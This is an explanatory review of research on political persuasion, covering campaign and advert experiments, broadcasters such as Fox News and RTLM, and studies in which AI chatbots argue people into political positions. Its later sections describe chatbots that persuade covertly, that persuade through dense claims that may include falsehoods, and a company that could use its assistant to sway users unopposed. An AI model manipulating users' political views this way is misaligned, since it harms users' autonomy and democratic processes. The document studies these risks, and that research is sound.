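In their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman report that targeting based on experiments gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. The comparisons were not fully randomised, and Kalla and Broockman warn that all the late exceptions could be flukes.

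They expect such successes to be rare, mainly because most voters don't answer surveys, so campaigns can't learn who is persuadable. That obstacle may not last, because a company whose chatbot has discussed abortion with its users would already have the information that the Oregon group paid to collect.

### Adverts and the people who choose them

Researchers have tested adverts more often in survey experiments than in the field. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran survey experiments nearly every week from March 2016 to the presidential election that November. Each time, a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched either one or two real campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then answered questions. Across 59 experiments with 34,000 people and 49 political adverts, the average advert moved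 opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Coppock and colleagues checked whether the small average hid large effects on particular groups. Independents were no easier to persuade than partisans, and residents of closely fought states responded much like everyone else. Attack adverts were about as effective as positive ones. For comparison, Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot also moved attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

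Participants in these surveys had to watch the advert and answered minutes later, so the same advert would probably have less effect outside a survey. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) used vote shares instead of surveys. They randomised Facebook and Instagram adverts in Florida in 2018, compared precincts that received the adverts with precincts that did not, and found a very small effect.

The largest collection of these experiments comes from campaigns themselves. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every test that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on the platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020, with 617 adverts and over 500,000 respondents. Because the archive is complete, nobody could have left out the adverts that didn't work. The average advert moved voting intention by 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential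 race, 1.2 points in 2020 races for lower offices and 2.3 points in 2018 races for lower offices. The standard deviation of the true effects across adverts was 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 points respectively.

These estimates imply a limit on how much a campaign can gain by writing better adverts. Suppose a campaign makes ten adverts, tests them perfectly and runs the best. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That would have raised the effect from 0.8 points to about 1.3 in the 2020 presidential race, and from 2.3 to about 4.6 in the 2018 races. With a hundred adverts, which a language model could write in minutes, the presidential figure would reach about 1.6. Real tests contain errors, so the true gains would be smaller. AI could therefore make a campaign's adverts up to twice as effective, but their effect would usually still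 be small. This limit might not apply to an AI system that produced a different kind of message, such as a conversation.

Campaigns need to test their adverts because nobody is good at predicting which ones will work. Hewitt and colleagues checked many theories of what makes an advert persuasive, such as that negative adverts, testimonials or new facts work best. The theories explained little of the variation in how well adverts worked, and features associated with success in 2018 were often not associated with it in 2020.

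Professional experience doesn't seem to help people predict which messages persuade either. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 written messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, and asked 1,524 political practitioners to predict those effects. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) gives the example of a cannabis group's message citing a poll in which 66% of Americans favoured legalisation. The practitioners did barely better than chance, although 91% had been directly involved in developing messages. Long experience and expertise in the issue made no meaningful difference.

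Over 21,000 members of the public also predicted the messages' effects. They greatly overestimated them, more so than the practitioners did. Once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this overestimation, the two groups were about equally accurate. So political professionals know something about how hard it is to persuade people, but little about which messages will do it.

Other experts may do somewhat better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven public health messages more accurately than laypeople did. But both experts and laypeople overestimated the effects.

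A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a strategist's opinion that a particular AI advert will work, or that it has backfired. Expert estimates of the typical effect deserve more weight, but the forecaster should allow for their tendency to be too high. None of these studies asked experts about an unfamiliar kind of persuasion, where practitioners would have even less experience to draw on. The dozen specialists Chen and colleagues consulted disagreed widely even about a YouTube advert.

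### Testing a whole campaign

One pollster has criticised field experiments by comparing them to a nutrition study in which one group eats a single potato chip and the other eats none. Nobody would expect the groups' health to differ, but that would not show that chips are harmless. Similarly, the effect of one more leaflet may reveal little about the combined effect of thousands of leaflets, calls and adverts.

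Evidence on turnout supports the complaint. Single visits raised turnout by at most a couple of percentage points in the experiments above, but Enos and Fowler (2015) estimated that the whole 2012 presidential campaign raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily targeted states. They state that this finding does not extend to persuasion.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of an eight-month advertising campaign. In 2020 the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It aimed them at moderate voters in five closely fought states who paid little attention to politics, and left out a random group of these voters for comparison. The average person in the targeted group received 754 adverts, about three a day.

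The adverts had no detectable effect on average turnout (the estimate was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model had classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump, a gap that was just statistically significant. Each group had about half a million members. If all of them would have voted the way they leaned, the adverts gained Biden about 3,600 votes across five states. His narrowest win in those states was by about 10,500 votes, in Arizona.

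Aggarwal and colleagues used turnout records, which don't show whom people voted for. They therefore couldn't tell whether the adverts made anyone switch sides, although their main result is often cited as evidence that 754 adverts failed to persuade. The adverts' timing might also have limited their effect on election day. According to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Acronym's spending on persuasion peaked in February, nine months before the vote.

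Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) did study the effect on votes in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. In cooperation with Meta, they removed all political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election and compared them with users who saw the usual number. The experiments covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the comparison group saw 23 political adverts a week on average, though half saw fewer than about nine.

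The removal had no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge, polarisation, donations or opinions of the candidates. Allcott and colleagues could rule out changes in attitudes to Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations, which is a tight limit. But they could not rule out a change in votes larger than Biden's winning margin in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Arizona or Georgia. They scored a vote for Trump as 1 and a vote for Biden as −1, and could rule out only changes of more than about 0.027 on that scale, which is 2.7 percentage points on the margin.

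Removing both parties' adverts might also hide two opposite effects. But Democrats saw mostly Democratic adverts and Republicans mostly Republican ones, so Allcott and colleagues could roughly estimate how many votes each party's spending gained. They ruled out more than 30 net votes per $1,000. An earlier estimate for television was about 6, so Facebook adverts could have been several times as cost-effective as television without this experiment detecting it. The finding is good evidence against claims that online advertising transforms elections, but it doesn't show whether the adverts were worth buying.

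Only 26% of the presidential adverts that people saw on Facebook were meant to persuade, while 46% were requests for donations. Undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had already decided.

*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) describes a related experiment in which people stopped using one of the two platforms entirely for six weeks, rather than only losing the adverts. Turnout and opinions of the candidates barely changed. Leaving Facebook may have lowered support for Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

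### Why the effects are small

Rival campaigns can cancel each other out in the national result even when both sides' messages work. Critics of the early research used this to explain why campaigns only seemed to have minimal effects. As Kalla and Broockman point out, it can't explain a finding of no effect in an experiment that randomises individuals. If one party sends letters to randomly chosen people, the other party doesn't know who received them, so it can't send its reply only to those people. Rival messages could still weaken the letters' effect, because by October both the people who got a letter and those who didn't have heard each side's case many times.

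Party loyalty is the most familiar explanation. Most Americans now agree with their party on most issues, so new information about a candidate's positions usually gives them another reason to vote as they already intended. Loyalty might also make people dismiss whatever the other side tells them.

Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested whether voters ignore new information or have little left to learn. During the 2020 presidential election, they showed 291 messages to samples totalling 113,742 people. Messages persuaded people more when they were about a candidate voters knew less about. This suggests that party loyalty is only part of why voters are hard to persuade, since otherwise their knowledge of the candidate should have mattered much less. Coppock and colleagues' finding that independents were no easier to persuade than partisans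 suggests the same.

Tests of early contact show that much of the persuasion that does occur fades. It may fade more slowly for some messages than for others. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, though the chatbot discussed a policy on which no campaign was arguing the other side.

Voters without firm opinions would be the easiest to persuade, but they are often the hardest to reach because they tend to follow politics least. The Facebook data fit this pattern, though partly because campaigns chose whom to target. Inattention can't explain why canvassing failed, since the canvassers spoke to each voter in person.

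If voters resist persuasion mainly because they already know the candidates and can rely on party labels, persuasion should be easier where they know less and have no labels. Ballot measure campaigns fit this well, as they moved the people they reached by about three points, although 12 of the 23 estimates come from one study of mail. A campaign that reached a fifth of voters with that effect would raise its share of the vote by about 0.6 points and its margin by about 1.3. In North Carolina, flyers left on doorsteps raised support for a candidate in a non-partisan race for the state's Supreme Court by 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly nine points, with a wide margin of error. The Swayable adverts also helped candidates for lower offices more than they helped Biden.

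The evidence on primaries is mixed. Kalla and Broockman's average effect is large, at 4.5 points, but very uncertain. Coppock and colleagues found that adverts had slightly less effect in the 2016 presidential primaries than in the general election, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Candidates in a presidential primary are often famous already, so the absence of a party label may not be enough to make voters easier to persuade.

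### When only one side is speaking

Nearly all the evidence of tiny effects comes from contests in which two well-funded sides campaigned heavily through familiar channels. A sceptic can argue that these experiments show little about messages that no opponent answers, or about channels that only one side controls. If the company running a chatbot with millions of users wanted to persuade them, the chatbot could be such a channel, and its messages could go unanswered.

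Saturation with campaign messages doesn't seem to explain why the effects are small. Most voters in Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments had no other visitor trying to persuade them, yet the visits still failed to change their votes close to the election. Campaigns do change votes on competitive ballot measures, even though voters hear many messages about those too. Coppock and colleagues found that an advert worked about as well in closely fought states, where people had seen many others, as it did elsewhere.

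Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that experiments probably exaggerate what campaigns achieve, because researchers isolate one message from everything else happening in real politics, often when voters are not yet thinking as partisans.

These replies address the number of messages better than their balance. An American living outside the closely fought states in 2016 saw fewer adverts but still heard about both Clinton and Trump every day. None of the experiments compared a race in which both sides campaigned with a race in which only one did. Kalla and Broockman propose that a party could randomly assign whole strategies to legislative districts. This would measure the combined effect of a campaign, but the other party could still respond.

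The right reference class therefore depends on what the AI system is doing. An AI-generated advert for a presidential candidate should be compared with other presidential adverts, so a forecaster should start from an effect well below one percentage point on the people who see it. A chatbot that argues unopposed about an obscure referendum is more like the ballot-measure campaigns, and like broadcasters such as Fox News that gave many viewers a new and one-sided source of political news.

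## Natural experiments in which broadcasters changed votes or behaviour

Campaign experiments test a single message or at most a few months of adverts, and researchers cannot randomly assign a television channel to half a country for four years. They have instead used natural experiments, in which an accident of history or geography determines who can receive a broadcast. These studies found that one broadcaster moved votes by half a percentage point and another by nearly nine points, and that a radio station may account for a tenth of the participation in a genocide. They are the best evidence that "minimal effects" describes ordinary campaigns rather than all communication.

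Comparing a channel's viewers with everyone else reveals little about the channel's influence, because people choose channels that suit them. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) report in *The Fox News Effect* that 37.5% of Fox News viewers called themselves Republicans in 2000, against 26.2% of other people. Fox may have made some viewers Republicans, or the channel may have attracted people who already were. Comparing places that could and couldn't get the channel avoids this problem, as long as the two sets of places would otherwise have voted alike.

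### Fox News on American cable

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. Most cable companies had a local monopoly and room for a limited number of channels, so a town's access to Fox depended heavily on which company served it and when that company had signed with Fox. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign, offered Fox in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where cable carried Fox than in towns where it didn't.

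The main risk to this estimate is that Fox went first to towns that were already turning Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that towns with Fox in 2000 had not made a similar shift between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996, when the channel could not have been responsible. However, an earlier draft of the paper found no effect of Fox, so an estimate this small is evidently sensitive to the data and method.

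About 35% of households could get Fox, so the national effect was only 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million, and an effect of 0.15 points there would be about 9,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan conclude that Fox was probably decisive. That seems right, though in an election so close many other small influences were decisive too.

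Fox also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, mostly in races that it did not cover, which suggests that it changed viewers' general politics as well as their opinion of Bush. Part of the gain came from conservatives in Democratic areas who would not otherwise have voted. The effect had not shrunk by 2004, whereas the effects of early persuasion in campaign experiments had mostly disappeared by election day.

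Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a different source of chance variation, the number a cable company gives each channel. People watch a channel more when it comes early in the line-up, and Fox's position varied from place to place for reasons unrelated to local politics. Satellite subscribers, whose line-up does not depend on the local cable company, did not watch more Fox where it had an early cable position, so the position did not just reflect local tastes. Among viewers whom the position led to watch an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news* puts the effect in 2008 at about 0.15 points for each extra minute of average weekly viewing.

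Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how voters choose channels and change their views, and used it to estimate Fox's total effect. The results were nearly 4 points for Bush in 2004 and more than 6 for John McCain in 2008, according to a Niskanen Center podcast. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were "larger than we expected". These estimates are much less certain than the 0.3-point one. At 0.15 points a minute, a 6-point effect requires the average person to watch 40 minutes of Fox a week, so the model extrapolates to a change in viewing about 16 times as large as the one behind the 0.3-point estimate. The estimates also depend on an assumption about what Fox's viewers would have watched instead.

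### A persuasion rate for Fox News

The 0.4 to 0.7 points are an average over whole towns, including everyone who never watched. To compare Fox with a canvasser, a forecaster needs its persuasion rate among viewers who were not already voting Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan's lowest estimate works like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican gain where cable carried Fox | | 0.42 points |
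| Extra residents who watched at least half an hour of Fox in a week | | 3.71% |
| Extra residents who watched any Fox in a week | 3.71 × 3.43 | 12.7% |
| Gain per extra viewer | 0.42 ÷ 12.7 | 3.3% |
| Adjusted for existing Republicans and for turnout | 3.3 ÷ 0.547 × 0.56 | 3.4% |

The 3.43 comes from CNN, for which DellaVigna and Kaplan had both kinds of audience figure. The last row includes two corrections that nearly cancel out. The first raises the rate, because the gain could come only from the 54.7% of voters who were not already Republican. The second lowers it, because only 56% of adults voted and each person persuaded therefore moved the vote share by more.

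Other reasonable methods give very different persuasion rates. Comparing towns within the same county, instead of the same congressional district, raises the rate to 8.3%. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour raises the district rate to 11.6% and the county rate to 28.3%. A persuasion rate for Fox should therefore be quoted with a definition of who counts as a viewer.

In the general-election experiments that Kalla and Broockman combined, late canvassing and phone calls shifted the people they reached towards the candidate by 0.58 percentage points. If half of those people already supported the candidate, the persuasion rate was about 1.2% (interval −1% to 3.3%). The standard error on Fox's 3.4% implies an interval from about 0.4% to 6.3%. These intervals overlap, so Fox may have been no more persuasive per person than a good canvasser. Getting supporters to vote can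 be easier than changing which candidate people support. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that canvassers in New Haven in 1998 persuaded 26% of the non-voters they reached to turn out.

Fox's advantage over the canvassers was mainly in how many people it reached and for how long. It added about an eighth of a town's residents to its typical weekly audience and kept broadcasting to them for years. No campaign could afford to canvass door to door for that long.

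### NTV in Russia and radio in Germany

The effects were much larger in Russia, where viewers had fewer channels to choose from. In the December 1999 parliamentary election, the government backed Unity, a party only a few months old. NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without the signal, adjusting for measurable differences between them. NTV cut Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

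Unity won 23% of the vote. If three-quarters of voters could get NTV and Unity lost 8.9 points among them, it would have won about 30% without the channel. Where its signal reached, NTV therefore dissuaded roughly three in ten of the people who would otherwise have voted for Unity, and a higher proportion of those who actually watched.

People without NTV had only state channels, which campaigned hard for Unity, so the 8.9 points could measure the effect of uncontradicted state television as easily as the effect of NTV. Unity was also too new to have loyal voters, and campaign experiments have found that people are easier to persuade about unfamiliar candidates. For both reasons, a forecaster shouldn't apply the figure to an American presidential race.

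German radio provides better evidence that a channel's effect depends on who controls it. Adena and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. Before 1933 the government broadcast its own political news and kept the Nazis off the radio, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where the signal was stronger. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the broadcasts, and by the 5 March election radio was helping the Nazis.

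Places with good reception surely differed from others in many ways, but fixed differences can't easily explain an effect that changed direction within five weeks. Radio was only one cause of the result. The Nazi vote share rose from 33% in November 1932 to 44% in March 1933. During the March campaign, the new government arrested its opponents and its stormtroopers beat them up.

Adena and colleagues also found that Nazi broadcasts later incited anti-Semitic acts and denunciations of Jews. The effect was greatest where anti-Semitism had historically been high, and it reversed where anti-Semitism had been low. Even a regime with a monopoly of the airwaves could fail to persuade people who disliked its message. Opposite effects like these can offset each other in a national average.

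### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. The international tribunal for Rwanda later convicted two radio journalists of inciting genocide. Straus observes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that the case became a textbook example of what hate speech can do.

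Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. The station's main transmitter stood on a mountain in the north-west, an extremist stronghold, so villages near it could have been more violent anyway. He therefore compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and controlled for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill happened to block the signal. He used software to predict the signal in each 90-by-90-metre square, and measured violence by the number of people prosecuted in each village, taken from local court records.

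Full RTLM coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62% to 69% compared with no coverage. Hardly any village had full coverage, so it is fairer to cite the effect of a typical difference in reception (one standard deviation), which was an increase of 12% to 13%. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect.

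Much of the effect was on people who may never have heard the broadcasts. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM drew 6,000 militia members into the violence in villages that received it and another 16,000 through the influence of neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the station persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

Researchers who interviewed perpetrators generally give radio a smaller role. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) collects their evidence. Most of the 210 perpetrators Straus interviewed said that people in their own area had mobilised them, and the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. In Maraba commune, the violence began the day after a visit from the new president, nearly two weeks after it had started elsewhere.

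Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, adds that reception is not the same as listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and at the market, and people without a radio listened at the homes of those who had one. Danning suspects that they also carried radios to their fields, as people did in Zambia and Kenya, and many Rwandan fields were on slopes with better reception than the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on his shop's roof, then told people what he had heard. Danning also removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and found that the model still predicted violence just as well in villages held back from the analysis.

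These objections weaken the estimate less than they appear to. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, the two groups differed less in exposure than the reception map implies, and the comparison would normally understate the station's effect. A 12% difference could also be real yet improve predictions very little, since villages differed enormously for other reasons. A more serious problem is that reception may have been correlated with something else that affected the outcome, such as whether people lived on slopes or in valleys.

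The interviews don't contradict a figure of 10% either, because it leaves 90% of the participation to other causes. According to the political science site Good Authority, Straus's main argument is that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. An average effect can't disprove that, because every village in the study was in that context. The exact figure of 10% deserves little confidence, but RTLM more likely than not increased the killing.

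RTLM told its listeners that the government wanted the killing, and that killers could keep their victims' property and would go unpunished. People could act on that information even if their opinion of the Tutsi stayed the same, as it may have for most listeners.

### What the large effects have in common

In the cases with large effects, people heard the broadcaster repeatedly, had few rival sources, and trusted it or believed it spoke for the government. One side also controlled what was broadcast. The table compares five cases, including West German television, which most East Germans could receive during the Cold War.

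| Case | Exposure | Rival sources | Voice | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, 2000 | Up to four years | Many | Private, openly conservative to many viewers | 0.4 to 0.7 points |
| NTV, 1999 | Several years | State television | Private, independent of the government | 8.9 points against the government party |
| German radio, 1933 | Five weeks under Nazi control | Newspapers, many of them under threat | Official | Reversed radio's earlier effect |
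| RTLM, 1994 | About a year | Few newspapers, one other national station | Popular, later the new government's | About 10% of participation |
| West German television | Decades | East German state media | Foreign | No detected effect on protests |

The last case, Western television in East Germany, does not fit with the others. East Germans watched Western channels for decades, had only state-controlled media at home and often trusted the Western news more. Yet Danning cites a 2015 study by Crabtree and colleagues that found no association between Western television and protests against the regime. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) had even found that Western television made East Germans more content with the regime, perhaps because many of them watched it for entertainment. News of the protests could also have spread by word of mouth to places without the signal, which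 would hide an effect. But the simplest explanation is that broadcasters have little power to produce behaviour they don't call for.

Fox changed votes even though its viewers could also watch CNN and the national networks, and even though it did not speak for the government. The four features are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect, though they may be necessary for a very large one. They also come from a list of famous successes, which is a poor basis for identifying causes. Researchers have less reason to study a station that changed nothing, and journals have less reason to publish the result.

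Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than this table. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller Fox effect in towns whose cable systems carried more channels, which supports the point about rivals. In Rwanda, listeners were suspicious of the government's own station but considered RTLM credible, so official stations aren't always trusted. The evidence on control is more about the direction of a broadcaster's effect than its size. Every broadcaster controls its own output, including the West German ones, but in Germany the same transmitters went from hurting the Nazis to helping them because control changed.

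### Measuring the same features for an AI assistant

The company that runs an AI assistant can measure exposure more easily than the other features. Martin and Yurukoglu's unit, minutes per week, would work if the company counted only conversations that touch on politics. Total use would mislead, because someone can spend hours on recipes and code. The company could also report how many people come back with political questions month after month.

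To measure rival sources, a researcher would need to survey users about where else they get political news and how often they check an assistant's answers. Different assistants count as rivals only if they disagree, so the researcher would also need to ask them all the same questions and compare the replies.

Researchers can survey people about how much they trust an assistant compared with a newspaper or a government website, but an experiment would be more informative. They could show people the same claim attributed to different sources and see when they believe it. Governments generally announce which assistants they use to answer the public, so researchers can check whether an assistant is an official source.

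A simple measure of control is the share of political conversations that go through each company's models. A measure that is harder to obtain is the number of people who could change an assistant's political answers without outsiders noticing. Outsiders can at least measure the slant of the answers. The economists Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo placed Fox to the right of its rivals by counting how often news programmes cited different think tanks, and the same method would work on an assistant's replies.

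If an assistant's launch were staggered, researchers could repeat the Fox study by comparing places or phones that got the assistant early with those that got it late. They would have to measure use as well as availability, because people can reach most assistants through a website. Similarly, in towns where cable did not carry Fox, 2.6% of residents still watched at least half an hour a week, possibly by satellite.

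## Experiments in which AI systems argue with people

Researchers can easily choose at random who talks to a chatbot, but they can't give a new television channel to a random half of a country. In such chatbot experiments, AI systems have often moved people's attitudes by around ten points on a 100-point scale. The adverts that left-leaning American campaigns tested for the 2020 presidential race moved voting intention by less than one point on average. The gap comes partly from AI's ability to persuade and partly from what the researchers asked about and how they arranged the conversations.

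### The standard design

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, is a typical example. Its attitude experiments worked like this:

1. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and paid them about £12 an hour.
2. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100.
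3. Software assigned the participant at random to a persuader or to a neutral chat. The AI persuaders had instructions to argue for the proposal. The neutral partner was also an AI model, but it discussed something non-political.
4. The two exchanged typed messages, typically six each over 14 minutes.
5. The participant rated the proposal again.
6. Months later, the researchers asked for another rating. Many studies skip this step.

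The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. If the persuaded group ends at 62 and the neutral group at 50, the effect is 12 points. Comparing the groups removes any change that comes merely from answering a question twice or from chatting with an AI.

Researchers differ in what they tell participants about their conversation partner. Hackenburg and colleagues did not say whether the partner was human, whereas participants in the election experiments described next knew that an AI would try to persuade them.

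### Policies and candidates

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Hackenburg and Margetts' *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (2025) reports 76,977 participants, while Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) reports more than 42,000. The larger figure probably counts people again each time they took part, since repeat participation is common in this research. The debater study of June 2026, for example, had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

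The average effect in the *Levers* study was about ten points, according to Simon. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model.

*Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, was published in *Nature* on the same day. It tested chatbots that talked with voters before three national elections, arguing for one of the two leading candidates for about six minutes. The US figures below come from Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) and Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), which also gives figures for the other two countries.

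| Election | Participants | Movement among people who opposed the candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that about one respondent in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). Lin and colleagues also tested a chatbot's persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where it moved sceptics by nearly 15 points (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*).

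These differences resemble those in campaign experiments, where messages worked better on ballot measures and on unfamiliar candidates. By 2024 Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, so a chatbot could tell them little in his favour that they did not already know. AI seems to be more persuasive than older methods, but less effective in the same situations as they are.

### Champion debaters, canvassers and adverts

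To find out whether AI could be more persuasive than skilled people, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited five groups of human persuaders and offered most of them large rewards. The 56 debaters, who also chose the issues, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

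| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

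AI moved people by about 13 points. The last row compares the debaters with a slightly higher AI result from the same round. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

For the coaching, the debaters used a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance. No individual did reliably better than AI either, since none of the 318 separate estimates for human persuaders was higher than AI's average.

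AI looks less dominant in formal debate. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model won 51.2% of its Oxford-style debates against human experts and came sixth out of 21 debaters. The study used a different model, and independent raters judged who had won, which is a different test from changing a listener's mind. But Oxford-style debates also normally give both sides equal time, unlike a private chat.

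Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The 14.7p difference is fairly precise, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p, but the ratio is much less precise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5p to 11.6p.

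Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that these donations were fractions of a pound and may be weak evidence about real giving. That seems right, because fundraisers usually want a regular payment from someone's own bank account, and persuading people to give up part of a bonus they have just received is much easier.

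Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift towards Harris as roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts, but the estimate for adverts came from earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with video more directly. In August 2025 they randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a political video of 30 to 60 seconds or a video about something else. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by 20.3 percentage points with the chatbots and 13.5 with the political video. A technical fault stopped the video on a second issue, the minimum wage, from playing, so they used an estimate from their earlier study. This put the video's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

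So the chatbot's effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 times the advert's. The videos' effects were also very large by the standards of presidential campaigns. Much of AI's apparent power in these experiments therefore comes from paying people to attend to a message and then immediately asking their views on policies about which opinions change easily. The chatbot also got more of people's attention than the video, since it typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, which takes several minutes to read and answer.

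### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the debater study, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore built a constrained version that waited as long as a debater and wrote about as much. It tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's lead over the experts came from how much it could write in the time available, and there is no sign that it argued better per word.

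The constrained AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unconstrained one, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller. Removing two-thirds of the claims reduced the effect by only about 30%, so extra facts seem to have diminishing returns. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect.

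The *Levers* experiments support the same explanation. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots given a basic instruction to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to provide many facts and plenty of evidence moved them by almost 11. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that ran the study with several universities, reports in *How do AI models persuade?* that this 27% gain was larger than the gain from any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot became far less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts.

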